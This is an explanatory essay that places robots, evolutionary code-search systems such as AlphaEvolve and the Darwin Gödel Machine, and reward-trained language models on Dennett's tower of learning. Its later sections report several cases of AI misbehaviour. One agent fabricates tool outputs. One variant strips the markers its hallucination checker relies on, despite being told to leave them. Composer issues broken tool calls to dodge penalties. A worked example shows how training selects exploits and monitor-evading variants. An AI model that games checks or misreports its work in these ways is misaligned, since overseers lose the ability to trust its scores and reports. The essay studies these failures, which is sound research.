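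One can also rank the floors by how much harm a mistake does, as in the example of the creature with ten possible actions. This ranking compares designs, so it doesn't depend on Dennett's history being right and can apply to things that did not evolve.

The line between the Darwinian floor and the floors above it is also useful in the philosophy of skill. Gilbert Ryle, who taught Dennett at Oxford, argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something takes more than doing it well. A well-regulated clock keeps good time, but we don't call it intelligent. Someone with know-how also regulates their own performance by trying things and adjusting to the results. The law of effect describes the simplest version of this.

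Ryle's idea can be read in two ways. On one reading, a person has know-how only if they acquired the skill through trial and correction. This seems too strict, since someone who somehow woke up able to swim would surely know how to swim. The other reading requires only that they would adjust if things changed. Suppose two animals gather yellow berries equally well until the berries become poisonous. One changes its behaviour after some bad experiences, and the other carries on as before. We may be inclined to say that only the animal that changed ever knew how to find food. On this view, the beavers that plastered mud over loudspeakers lacked know-how in that respect, however good their dams were, unless they could have learned to stop.

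Even the lowest boundary, between Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures, may not be strict. In 2014 Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler reported that mice conditioned to fear an odour passed the fear on through their sperm to the next two generations. If the finding holds up, a condition Godfrey-Smith is careful to include, an animal's descendants can be born with something it learned by association, without natural selection among variants.

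## Robots built to match the floors of the tower

Animals are hard to place on Dennett's tower partly because nobody can see directly how they choose what to do. Robots are easier in this respect because people wrote their programs. In *Experiments in artificial culture*, Winfield and Blackmore (2022) sorted several kinds of laboratory robot by Dennett's floors. Alan Winfield is a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, where the experiments ran for more than ten years. Susan Blackmore is a psychologist who writes about memes, Richard Dawkins's name for units of culture that spread by imitation. The tower helped inspire the later robots, but Winfield and Blackmore assigned the earlier ones to floors only after building them.

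### Robots that copy each other's dances

The earliest robots, the Copybots, only imitate one another. Each has two wheels and a low-resolution camera, and wears a red skirt that makes it easier for the others to see. One performs a short "dance" of turns and straight moves while another watches, and then they swap roles.

The learner has no access to the teacher's program, so it works from video. It estimates the teacher's position in each frame from the place and size of the red skirt, finds the points where the teacher stopped to turn, fits straight lines between them and converts the result into motor commands. This process introduces errors, which the researchers wanted. They reasoned that the dances should evolve if copying errors supply variation and each robot selects which of its stored dances to perform.

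*On Embodied Memetic Evolution and the Emergence of Behavioural Traditions in Robots* (Winfield and Erbas, 2011) describes a trial in which two robots started with the same dance, a triangle with 15 cm sides. The first copy was an angular figure of eight. The researchers scored each copy by averaging its accuracy in angles, lengths and number of segments, with 1 for a perfect copy. The figure of eight scored 0.47. Its lengths were fairly accurate, at 0.75, but it had five segments instead of three, which gives 0.33 under their formula.

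The other robot then copied the figure of eight almost perfectly, scoring 0.94. Both robots now had a version of the figure of eight in memory, and since they picked stored dances at random with equal probability, they became more likely to perform it. Of the 13 dances in the trial, ten were figures of eight or close variants. The triangle appeared twice more, but neither robot went on to perform a copy of it.

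The figure of eight did not take over again in repeat trials, so its success seems to have depended on one bad copy followed by a good one. The rule for choosing dances also mattered. When the robots always performed the dance they had learned most recently, errors accumulated and a square soon became badly distorted. When they favoured the dances they had seen most often, the dances changed too little.

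Winfield and Blackmore report that dances were more stable when robots had limited memory than when they had none or an unlimited amount. In one experiment, four robots each kept only the last five dances they had learned. At the end, 12 of the 20 dances in their memories belonged to a single family descended from a triangle.

These trials did not test whether a dance was useful. A dance lasted if the robots copied it well, and over time the dances became easier to copy. Dennett had warned that words and techniques can spread in the same way.

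A later version of the Copybots did have such a test. Two robots each learned by reward to cross their own area from one corner to the opposite one, which took several hours by trial and error alone. Occasionally, one drove to a gap in the other's area, watched for a few minutes and added a fragment of what it had seen to its own learning. Robots that did this learned faster, and copying errors sometimes sped up their learning further, perhaps because a bad copy occasionally gave a robot a better move than the one it had watched. The robots could use reward to sort useful copies from useless ones, a check that blind copiers lack in Rogers's model.

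### A simulator inside the robot

The researchers gave their later robots a Consequence Engine, a program that simulates actions before the robot performs any. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot on its own.

A tracking system first locates the robot and the things around it. The engine loads this scene into a simulator that contains a model of the world, a model of the robot and an exact copy of the robot's controller. It then simulates the next 10 seconds for each action the robot could take, typically about 30 actions. An evaluator rates the outcomes and passes its ratings to the real controller, which selects an action. The cycle repeats every half second, so the engine must simulate 300 seconds in half a second, or 600 times faster than real time.

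*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) explains how the ratings work for a robot that has to travel along a corridor. An action has a higher base value the further it takes the robot towards the far end. If the simulation predicts that another robot will come within 22 cm, the program subtracts a penalty, typically a hundred times the largest base value. For example, going straight on might be worth 10 points, the most of any action, and swerving left 7. If going straight on would bring the robot too close to another, its value falls to −990 and the robot swerves. If every action looks dangerous, the robot normally takes the one with the highest remaining value.

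In the corridor experiment, a robot with a Consequence Engine had to get past five others that moved at random and had only simple obstacle avoidance. They stood in for people looking at their phones. Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* reports a "danger ratio" of about 20% for a robot that only reacted to obstacles and zero for the robot with the engine. The safer robot took slightly longer and travelled slightly further.

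The result is impressive, but the experimental setup made the engine's task much easier. A commercial motion-capture system supplied every robot's position, and the simulator ran the same control code as the real robots. People in a real corridor would be much harder to predict. Programmers had also written the engine's models by hand, although Blum and colleagues point out that a robot could learn them instead.

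In the experiment that followed, two robots, each with a Consequence Engine, approached each other like pedestrians on a pavement. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports that they passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the other, they turned into each other's path and did the awkward dance that people do before getting past. Five runs are too few to establish a rate, but Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) reports such dances in between one in ten and one in five simulated trials.

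The dance happens because each engine predicts that the other robot will keep going straight. That is reasonable when the other robot makes no predictions, but here both robots do, and when they turn at the same moment both predictions are wrong. In one simulated trial, each robot turned five times before they got past each other, and Winfield did not yet know what had ended the impasse. A Popperian creature may find other Popperian creatures especially hard to predict, because their actions depend on their own predictions.

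Winfield's team also built a robot that intervened when its engine predicted that another robot, standing in for a person, was heading into danger. It did this reliably when only one robot needed rescuing. When two did, it set off towards one and then switched to the other in three of five trials. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". The researchers had given it no rule for choosing between the two, and its engine kept re-evaluating the options, perhaps choosing a new action every second.

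### Robots that would tell stories

Richard Gregory told the researchers that they would really be onto something when their robots started telling each other stories. Winfield and Blackmore say this remark directly inspired the Storybots.

A Storybot would simulate an action in its Consequence Engine and, instead of performing it, describe the action and its predicted result aloud, for example "If I turned left, I would collide with the wall". A second robot would recognise the words, convert them back into an action and run it in its own simulator. The robots would sometimes mishear one another, so stories would change in the retelling, as the Copybots' dances did.

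The researchers had built and tested the Consequence Engine, and the humanoid robots they chose for the Storybots already had microphones, loudspeakers and speech software. The storytelling was only a proposal. Winfield called it a thought experiment in 2018, and the later paper describes the experiments as in preparation and reports no results.

It also isn't clear how much the listener would gain. In the basic design, both robots have the same kind of simulator, so the listener could probably have tested a left turn without hearing about it. If the speaker's model is wrong about walls, the listener's is likely to be wrong in the same way. A story would be more useful if it described something the listener had not encountered, such as a hazard in another part of the arena. But the basic Storybots would clear their memory after each cycle of simulation, so the warning would soon be lost.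 Winfield and Blackmore suggest adding a long-term memory and having each robot retell the stories its engine rates as most dangerous. With these additions, the robots could pass on warnings much as Gregorian creatures do.

### Testing the classification

Winfield and Blackmore place their robots on the tower as follows.

| Robot | Darwinian | Skinnerian | Popperian | Gregorian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
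| Basic Copybots | Yes | No | No | No |
| Copybots that also learn by reward | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Robots with a Consequence Engine | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Storybots (proposed) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Every robot counts as Darwinian, because its designers selected it from many possible designs. This stretches the term a long way, since Dennett meant his lowest floor to work without a designer. If robots qualify because natural selection produced their designers, then so does every artefact, including scissors, and the column would not distinguish one robot from another. The basic Copybots don't fit the usual description of a Darwinian creature either, since their behaviour changes during their lifetime, and their dances vary and get copied rather than the robots themselves.

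The Popperian column is much more convincing. A robot with a Consequence Engine predicts what each action would lead to and chooses on that basis, as Godfrey-Smith's strict criterion requires. Winfield and Blackmore credit Godfrey-Smith with noticing that an internal model is of little use without a way to evaluate consequences, and they found that they had to build an evaluator. The evidence that these robots meet the criterion is better than the evidence for any crow or rat, because anyone can inspect the program.

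However, the same robots are not Skinnerian, because they do not learn by reward and the basic engine discards its evaluations after every cycle. They therefore depart from Dennett's tower, in which every Popperian creature is also Skinnerian.

This makes it harder to justify keeping the Copybots off the Gregorian floor. Winfield and Blackmore admit that imitation might suggest the Copybots are Gregorian, but rule this out because the robots have no internal model. They argue that an internal model is the defining characteristic of Popperian creatures "and hence also" of Gregorian ones. That argument relies on the floors being nested. If a robot can be Popperian without being Skinnerian, we need another reason to think it couldn't be Gregorian without being Popperian.

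The table suggests a better reason, which is that the Copybots lack a mind tool such as language. One of the robots with a Consequence Engine lacks one too, although it can imitate. It watches another robot and uses its simulator to infer that robot's goal. If the other robot takes a detour when the direct path is clear, the imitator treats the detour as part of the goal and copies it. If an obstacle blocked the direct path, the imitator ignores the detour and goes straight to the destination. This robot has an internal model and learns from others, yet the table classes it only as Popperian. Godfrey-Smith's mimetic creature probably describes the Copybots better than anything on Dennett's tower.

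### Whether a machine can skip floors

Winfield and Blackmore ask whether intelligence has to be built one floor at a time, or whether robots might skip floors on the way to cumulative culture. They left the question open in a June 2021 preprint. In the published version, they explain that they could skip the Skinnerian floor because they had hard-coded the robots' abilities, and they call this a "serious break" with Dennett's framework. They consider the break justified because evolving each ability in turn is far beyond current evolutionary robotics, and because they had already shown that robots can learn by reward.

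The robots show that a machine can have a working Popperian tester without learning by reward. This doesn't refute Dennett's account of how such testers first arose, because his account concerns creatures that nobody designed, whereas an engineer can install a tester directly. None of these robots had cumulative culture, so it is still open whether a machine can skip floors on the way to it.

Skipping the Skinnerian floor also has a drawback, because the robot in the corridor can't learn from its collisions. It avoids whatever its designers defined as dangerous. If 22 cm turned out to be too close, a robot that learned could start keeping a greater distance, but this one would repeat the mistake until somebody changed the number. It resembles Dennett's pilot who has only read the book, except that the pilot can learn from a bad landing.

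Winfield (2007) had already proposed another floor for the tower in a blog post, *Walterian Creatures*. He named its inhabitants after W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist who built early autonomous robots. Walterian creatures would be artificial and could redesign their own bodies as part of generating and testing. Winfield imagines a robot exploring an unfamiliar planet. It simulates the evolution of new body parts at high speed, picks the ones that suit the conditions and rebuilds itself. He compares this to a person who falls into a river and grows gills in time to avoid drowning.

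Walterian creatures would also share skills directly, by downloading what any one of them had learned. This would be much faster than watching and copying, but it would remove the copying errors that gave the Copybots new dances. The researchers had deliberately prevented the Copybots from sending each other their programs. Walterian creatures would need another source of variety, which simulated evolution might provide. Like Rogers's copiers, they could also acquire a skill that worked for the robot that learned it but was wrong for their own conditions.

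## Programs that evolve by mutation and selection

Winfield's self-redesigning robot is imaginary, but people have been evolving computer programs for decades. In the traditional method, a computer makes random changes to a population of programs, runs them all and copies the ones that score best. This is slow, because a random change to a working program usually breaks it. More recently, researchers have asked language models to propose the changes instead. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls these models "intelligent mutation operators".

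Two systems from 2025 are examples. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve to improve programs for mathematics and engineering. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent (a language-model agent that writes and repairs software) edits its own code.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a first program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a function that scores each program. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, the system then repeats a cycle:

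1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It shows these programs and their scores to a language model, which proposes a change to the parent.
3. It applies the change and runs the resulting child through the evaluator.
4. It stores promising children in the database, where they can become parents.

A full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, so the evaluator can start with easy tests and drop the programs that fail them. The database also has to stay varied, or the search would produce only minor variations on the current best program.

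AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which had not been improved on for this case in 56 years, takes 49. The new method also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers, so it can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, with a larger percentage reduction each time. Applied five times over to matrices with 1,024 rows, it takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 10% fewer.

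AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods, rather than evolving a method directly. In Dennett's terms, that program is a crane. The changes to it that led to faster methods took 15 mutations. AlphaEvolve took much the same approach to more than 50 open mathematical problems, matching the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beating it in about 20%.

Google now uses the system routinely. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update on its own product, Google DeepMind reports that the system helps design Google's AI chips and cut the amount of data one of Google's databases has to write by 20%.

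### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a practical AI system, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues test the changes instead. The agent's language model stays frozen, and only the code around it, such as its instructions and tools, evolves.

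The search starts with one agent and adds others to an archive. It chooses parents at random, giving each agent the weight

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of test tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. One that solved only 20% has a weight of 0.047, so the search is about a tenth as likely to choose it. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen.

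Usually, a second language model then reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child. The child attempts 10 tasks and, if it does well enough, 50 more. The archive keeps any child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, so selection acts mainly through the choice of parents. Keeping lower-scoring children helped, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

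After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The evolved agents had better tools, such as an editor that could replace one passage instead of rewriting a whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and picked the best.

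Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one of its parts. Polyglot, the second benchmark, consists of programming exercises in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
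| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive seems to matter most, since the version without one hardly improved. But Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%, so we don't know how much the other figures would vary between runs.

The evolved agents were also tested with different language models. With a newer model, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the benchmark's tasks, while the first agent solved 19.0%. On Polyglot, the evolved agent had almost no advantage with the newer model (36.8% against 35.6%). Some of the improvements were clearly general, but others may have worked only with the model they evolved with.

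### Successors

Several later systems change how the search chooses or edits agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how its descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task before choosing what to change. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite the procedure that generates modifications.

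The method is also getting cheaper. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten records for fitting circles into a shape at a total cost of $28. It uses a single script that calls a language model once per iteration and keeps no database of earlier programs.

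### Whether this is the Darwinian floor

Both systems look Darwinian in form. The candidates are whole programs, selection works on a population, and no individual program needs to learn. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents do edit themselves, but each edit creates a child and leaves the parent unchanged. The language model that proposes the changes doesn't learn from the search either. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve on this point with TTT-Discover, which adapts the model's weights to the problem. Because a person writes the test, the process is closer to pigeon breeding than to natural selection, though breeding also selects among variants.

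AlphaEvolve is hard to place on the Darwinian floor because variation there is supposed to be blind, and its language model has learned from an enormous amount of human code and mathematics. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (Nielson and Elton, 2021) drops Campbell's word "blind" and counts as Darwinian any process that produces variants, by whatever means, and keeps the better ones. That definition includes AlphaEvolve, but it also includes game-playing programs that search through moves and the ordinary training of neural networks, so it puts most of artificial intelligence on the same floor.

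I think it is more useful to separate two ways a mutation can be informed. Whatever proposes the mutation may have general knowledge of what tends to work, or it may respond to the parent program's particular problem.

Language models bring general knowledge to the search. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of proposals from small models, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands from larger ones. Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve does better as the underlying model improves. But AlphaEvolve also gives its models more context and lets them change much longer programs, so the larger models may not explain the whole difference from FunSearch. Neither team replaced the language model with random edits, which would be the most direct way to measure what its knowledge contributes.

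The evidence that mutations respond to the parent's problem is much weaker. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that bacteria become resistant to a virus through chance mutations that occur before they meet it, not in response to it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) applies the same sort of test to the Darwin Gödel Machine. The search picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random to show as feedback. If seeing that failure directs the change, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

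Basing a modification on a failed task did not make the child more likely to solve that task. In 145 modifications, the child solved it 12 times, when about 16 would be expected if the choice of task had made no difference. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points. Three different failures even led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines.

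This result doesn't show that the feedback was useless, because the system prompts for general improvements, and a change that removed a cause common to all the failures would help with the others just as much. Other setups give different results. When He had a small language model revise its own written instructions after seeing a failure and the correct answer, the revisions fixed that failure 52% of the time and other failures 27% of the time. But these targeted revisions lowered the overall score by 19 points on average, partly because they disturbed a line about the length and format of answers.

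Selection may account for most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement. One analysis of its runs found that a typical change fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. In simulations where changes had no average effect on the score, selection alone produced a median best score of 51%, close to the 50% Zhang and colleagues observed. The settings for these simulations came from the same runs, so the match shows only that selection could explain the result.

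They also suggest another explanation for the lower score of the version in which the first agent made all the edits. Zhang and colleagues attribute that score to the lack of compounding self-improvement. He found no sign that better agents made better edits, but agents that edited themselves produced a working child in 49% of attempts on SWE-bench, against 33% when the first agent did the editing. Better editing tools may simply have produced more working children to select from.

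So the variation is informed by general knowledge, but in this system it was not detectably aimed at the failure that prompted it, which makes it closer to biological mutation than one might expect. Oddly, the general knowledge comes from code and mathematics. These are mind tools, which Dennett put on the Gregorian floor, so here the lowest process in his tower depends on products of the highest. Dennett could easily accept this, since he thought any selective generator came from earlier rounds of generating and testing. But this is another case, like the robots that plan without learning from reward, in which engineers don't have to follow the order of the floors.

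### What selection keeps

Selection keeps whatever passes the test, including programs that exploit a flaw in it. Researchers noticed this long before language models, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects examples. When Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures for speed in the 1990s, some grew tall and gained speed by falling over. A program that evolved repairs for faulty software made a sorting routine return an empty list, which counted as sorted because it had nothing out of order.

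The most worrying example comes from Charles Ofria, who was evolving digital organisms and wanted to prevent them from replicating faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the ones that sped up. The organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the test environment's inputs, and kept replicating quickly elsewhere. This required no understanding of the test, because selection favored mutants that happened to behave differently during it.

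The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar case. Its language model sometimes falsely wrote that it had run a tool and made up the output. Zhang and colleagues set the system to evolve agents that did this less. The agent's code recorded markers whenever it really used a tool, and the scoring function detected invented tool use by searching for those markers in the model's own text. After two changes in its lineage, one variant got a perfect score because it had stopped recording the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The scoring function could no longer detect the invented tool use, but the problem remained.

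The variant's change may not have been an attempt to cheat. It replaced the markers with a tidier way of recording the same events, which a programmer might do for good reasons. But the score doesn't show whether a change that disables the test was deliberate, and selection would favour it either way. An honest variant in the same run scored 1.67 out of 2, so a search based on score alone would have selected the variant that hadn't solved the problem.

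Large searches make such accidents more likely. If one change in a thousand exploits a flaw in the evaluator, a search that tries 80 changes has about an 8% chance of finding at least one exploit, and a search that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance. A single exploit can spread, because a high score makes a program more likely to become a parent. A language model that knows how software tests work might produce exploits more often, though the older cases show that random mutation can find them too.

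The best score in a search can also be inflated without any exploit, because it is often partly luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports both problems. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and ran into unintentional reward hacking. The evolved probes also improved less in the final tests than the researchers had expected.

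### What limits the danger

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. The agents could change their own code but not the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. The archive recorded every change, so people could read the code of the variant with the perfect score and see why it scored so well. Reward hacking is harder to diagnose when it lies in a trained model's weights.

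A fixed evaluator is a weak safeguard if programs can change the records it relies on. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring function from the agents, which made exploits less frequent, but the variant changed those records without needing to see or alter the function. *RadonBench* (2026), a set of geometry problems for search programs, guards against this well. It allows only four functions to evolve, and its evaluator recalculates the relevant properties of every answer from scratch.

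Mathematics suits this kind of checking. AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded the numbers in each proposed multiplication method so it could check the method exactly, which leaves little for a program to exploit. Writing an exact test of whether an agent is honest about its tools is much harder. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that even in mathematics, experts spent months discovering constraints they had not thought to state.

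Some newer systems relax these limits. *MEMENTO* (2026) first evolves the evaluator, using votes by language models to choose among candidates, then fixes it for the main search. *Hyperagents* keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's overall search process but argues that a fully self-referential system should in principle also be able to modify its own evaluation. Such a system could raise its score by making the test easier.

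Reading the code may also become a less effective safeguard. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make agents too complicated to understand. Google's chips already include an AlphaEvolve circuit that the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls "so counterintuitive yet efficient". Engineers can check whether a circuit computes the right function even if they would never have designed it that way, but they have no comparable check for most of what a coding agent does.

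## Language models trained by reward

The language model that proposed changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine did all its learning before the search began. Developers train such models in two main stages. In the first, the network learns to predict text that people have written. Only the second follows the law of effect, because the network produces its own answers and a reward makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

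### Prediction first, reward second

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts each token of a real document from the ones before it. A training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The model doesn't have to find the right token by itself, because the document supplies it. The adjustment favors that token even if the model had given it a probability of one in a million.

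Pretraining is instructive learning, like the conditioning of Pavlov's dogs, and involves no judgement of good or bad outcomes. A pretrained network given the start of a badly written program may well continue it badly, because bad code tends to follow bad code in its training text.

In reinforcement learning, the candidates are the model's own answers to a task. The reward may come from a program that runs tests, from human ratings or from another model.

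Dennett's category of ABC learning covers both pretraining and training by reward. He treats connectionist networks as learning by reinforcement, but researchers trained many of those networks by showing them the correct output, as in pretraining. Godfrey-Smith's distinction between Humean and Skinnerian creatures separates the two stages, and their order matches his suggestion that Humean creatures came first. Engineers use this order because a reward can strengthen only what the model produces, and a network with random weights would almost never produce a working program.

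Skinner's view, as Dennett (2018) put it, was "operant conditioning all the way up". Language models don't fit that view even in their first stage of training, because they learn language through prediction before reward starts to shape them. This pretraining isn't trial and error, even if the people who wrote the training texts gained their knowledge by generating and testing.

### One step of reinforcement learning

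The simplest rule for learning from reward is the policy-gradient update:

θ ← θ + α *r* ∇ log π(*a*).

θ stands for the model's weights, *a* is the answer it produced, π(*a*) is the probability the model assigned to that answer, and *r* is the reward. ∇ log π(*a*) is the direction to change the weights to make the answer more probable, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The answer becomes more likely if *r* is positive, and the weights stay the same if *r* is zero.

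Pretraining uses almost the same formula, but it leaves out *r* and takes *a* from a document instead of from the model. Instruction and selection therefore differ in where the candidate comes from and whether anything tests it, rather than in the arithmetic of a single step.

An invented example shows what the rule does when the test has a flaw. Suppose a coding model has two equally likely actions: writing an honest solution, which passes an automatic checker 40% of the time, and using an exploit, which passes 90% of the time. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The model stores one number for each action, called its preference. The probability of an action is *e* raised to its preference, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each of the two preferences.

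In this small model, the formula raises the preference for a rewarded action by α(1 − π) and lowers the other preference by the same amount. With a learning rate of 1 and both probabilities at 50%, a pass moves each preference by 0.5.

| Outcome | Chance | Change in honest preference | Chance × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution passes | 20% | +0.5 | +0.100 |
| Exploit passes | 45% | −0.5 | −0.225 |
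| Either one fails | 35% | 0 | 0 |

The preference for the honest solution is expected to fall by 0.125, and the preference for the exploit to rise by 0.125. The gap between them is now 0.25, so the probability of an honest solution falls from 50% to 1/(1 + *e*^0.25), or about 44%. The honest solution becomes less likely, even though it is rewarded whenever it passes, because the exploit passes more often.

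Repeating the expected step ten times lowers the honest action's probability to about 13%. The pass rate rises from 65% to 84%, so a developer who watched only the score would think training was going well. But passes earned by honest work fall from 20% of all attempts to about 5%.

Fixing the checker late is also less effective than fixing it early. If the checker had rejected the exploit from the start, the first step would have raised the honest action's probability from 50% to 55%. If the developers fix the checker after ten steps, the next step raises it only from 13% to 14%, because the model now produces few honest attempts for the reward to strengthen.

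Instead of closing the loophole, developers might give no reward when a monitor catches the exploit. In this example, the monitor would have to catch more than five in nine exploits (about 56%) before training began to favour the honest solution. If some versions of the exploit are harder to catch than others, training would also select for those versions, because they earn more reward.

Real training adds the problem of credit assignment, which Dennett thought language had helped people to solve. The reward often comes only at the end of an attempt, and the simple rule then strengthens every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reports that one attempt by its coding model can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. For Composer 2.5, a version of that model, Cursor added targeted feedback in words to the reward, so the stage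 that was supposed to work by selection now includes some instruction.

### Whether a frozen model can learn from reward

Developers usually freeze a model's weights before they release it. Reward cannot change the weights after that, so the model resembles a Darwinian creature, whose behaviour is fixed at birth. Dennett defined Skinnerian creatures by what they can do during their lives. By that definition, a frozen model is Skinnerian only if it can learn from reward without changing its weights, though one could still call it Skinnerian because of how it acquired its habits.

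It might do so through its context, the text in front of it. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a frozen model the same task repeatedly, each time showing it all its earlier attempts and their numerical rewards. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which also supplied the rewards by rating how likely each step was to lead to a solution.

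After 50 rounds, the model had solved 90% of 100 problems at least once. Sampling separate answers solved 49%, even with a perfect checker to pick the best one. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the rewards or showed the model only its last three attempts. Song and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning emerges while the model is running. They call their evidence a "duck test" because the process behaves as a reinforcement-learning algorithm would.

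Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested the rewards more directly by keeping the procedure and changing only the numbers beside the attempts. In different runs, the model saw the true rewards, reversed rewards that made the worst attempt seem the best, random numbers, or no numbers. On two sets of programming problems and a text-based science game, it improved by nearly the same amount in all four conditions. Reversing the rewards slightly lowered performance on the programming problems, but the model still did much better than one with no earlier attempts to look at.

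In a second experiment, six models received fixed sets of attempts, so that only the rewards differed between conditions. Of 360 pairings of a model with a problem, 213 showed no improvement over answering without any earlier attempts. Another 133 improved, but did at least as well with random or reversed rewards as with true ones. Only 14 improved most when the rewards were true. The scoring may exaggerate the contrast slightly, because a tie counted as a sign that the reward didn't matter, and an easy problem could produce a tie because the model solved it in every condition.

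One of the models reproduced a particular failed program in 0.7% of its answers when it had seen no earlier attempts. When Kwon and colleagues showed it that program among others, with its true low score attached, the rate rose to 2.5%. Telling the model not to imitate repeated failures hardly changed this. Under the law of effect, a punished action should become less common, but here an action became more common because the model had seen it. The true score lowered the rate a little, since the rate was 3.1% when the attempts were shown without scores. Kwon and colleagues estimate that the reward had at most about 14% as much influence as the presence of the attempt.

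Although the two studies reach different conclusions, both found that models improve when they see their earlier attempts and that models register the rewards. In one model that Song and colleagues examined, 29% of the attention heads they studied (components that weigh up different parts of the text) responded differently to high-reward and low-reward answers. The studies disagree about how much the rewards matter. Kwon and colleagues tested no model with more than 100 billion weights, so larger models may make better use of rewards. The tasks and instructions also differed. Song and colleagues usually alternated between asking for something new and asking for the best answer so far, and their main measure counted a problem as solved if any attempt had succeeded.

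On this evidence, small and medium-sized frozen models seem to imitate their own past attempts more than they learn from reward. That would make them closer to Godfrey-Smith's mimetic creature than to Skinner's pigeons. Kwon and colleagues studied only raw attempts with scores, so we don't know from their result whether a model could learn more from written notes about what went wrong.

### Models that keep learning after release

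Cursor has tried the other solution, which is to keep changing the weights. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains Composer on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs a set of tests on the result. If the new version isn't noticeably worse, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

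In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company reported these modest gains itself. Composer learns by reward while people use it, which makes it closer to Dennett's Skinnerian creature than a model whose training has ended.

Composer is an unusual learner because the copy that annoys a user doesn't learn from it during the conversation. Training pools that failure with failures from other users' conversations, and a few hours later all users may get a slightly changed model as a result. Unlike a rat, which has to learn from its own mistakes, Composer learns from the mistakes of all its copies at once. This can also give every user a model with a new bad habit within hours.

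Jackson and colleagues report two such habits. In one, Composer learned to misuse the tools it works with, such as a command that reads a file. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which the tool call was invalid. Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. The policy-gradient rule can produce this behavior even if the model does not plan it. A negative reward makes a failed edit less probable, and since the probabilities must add up to one, the alternatives become more probable, including the broken call, which carries no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

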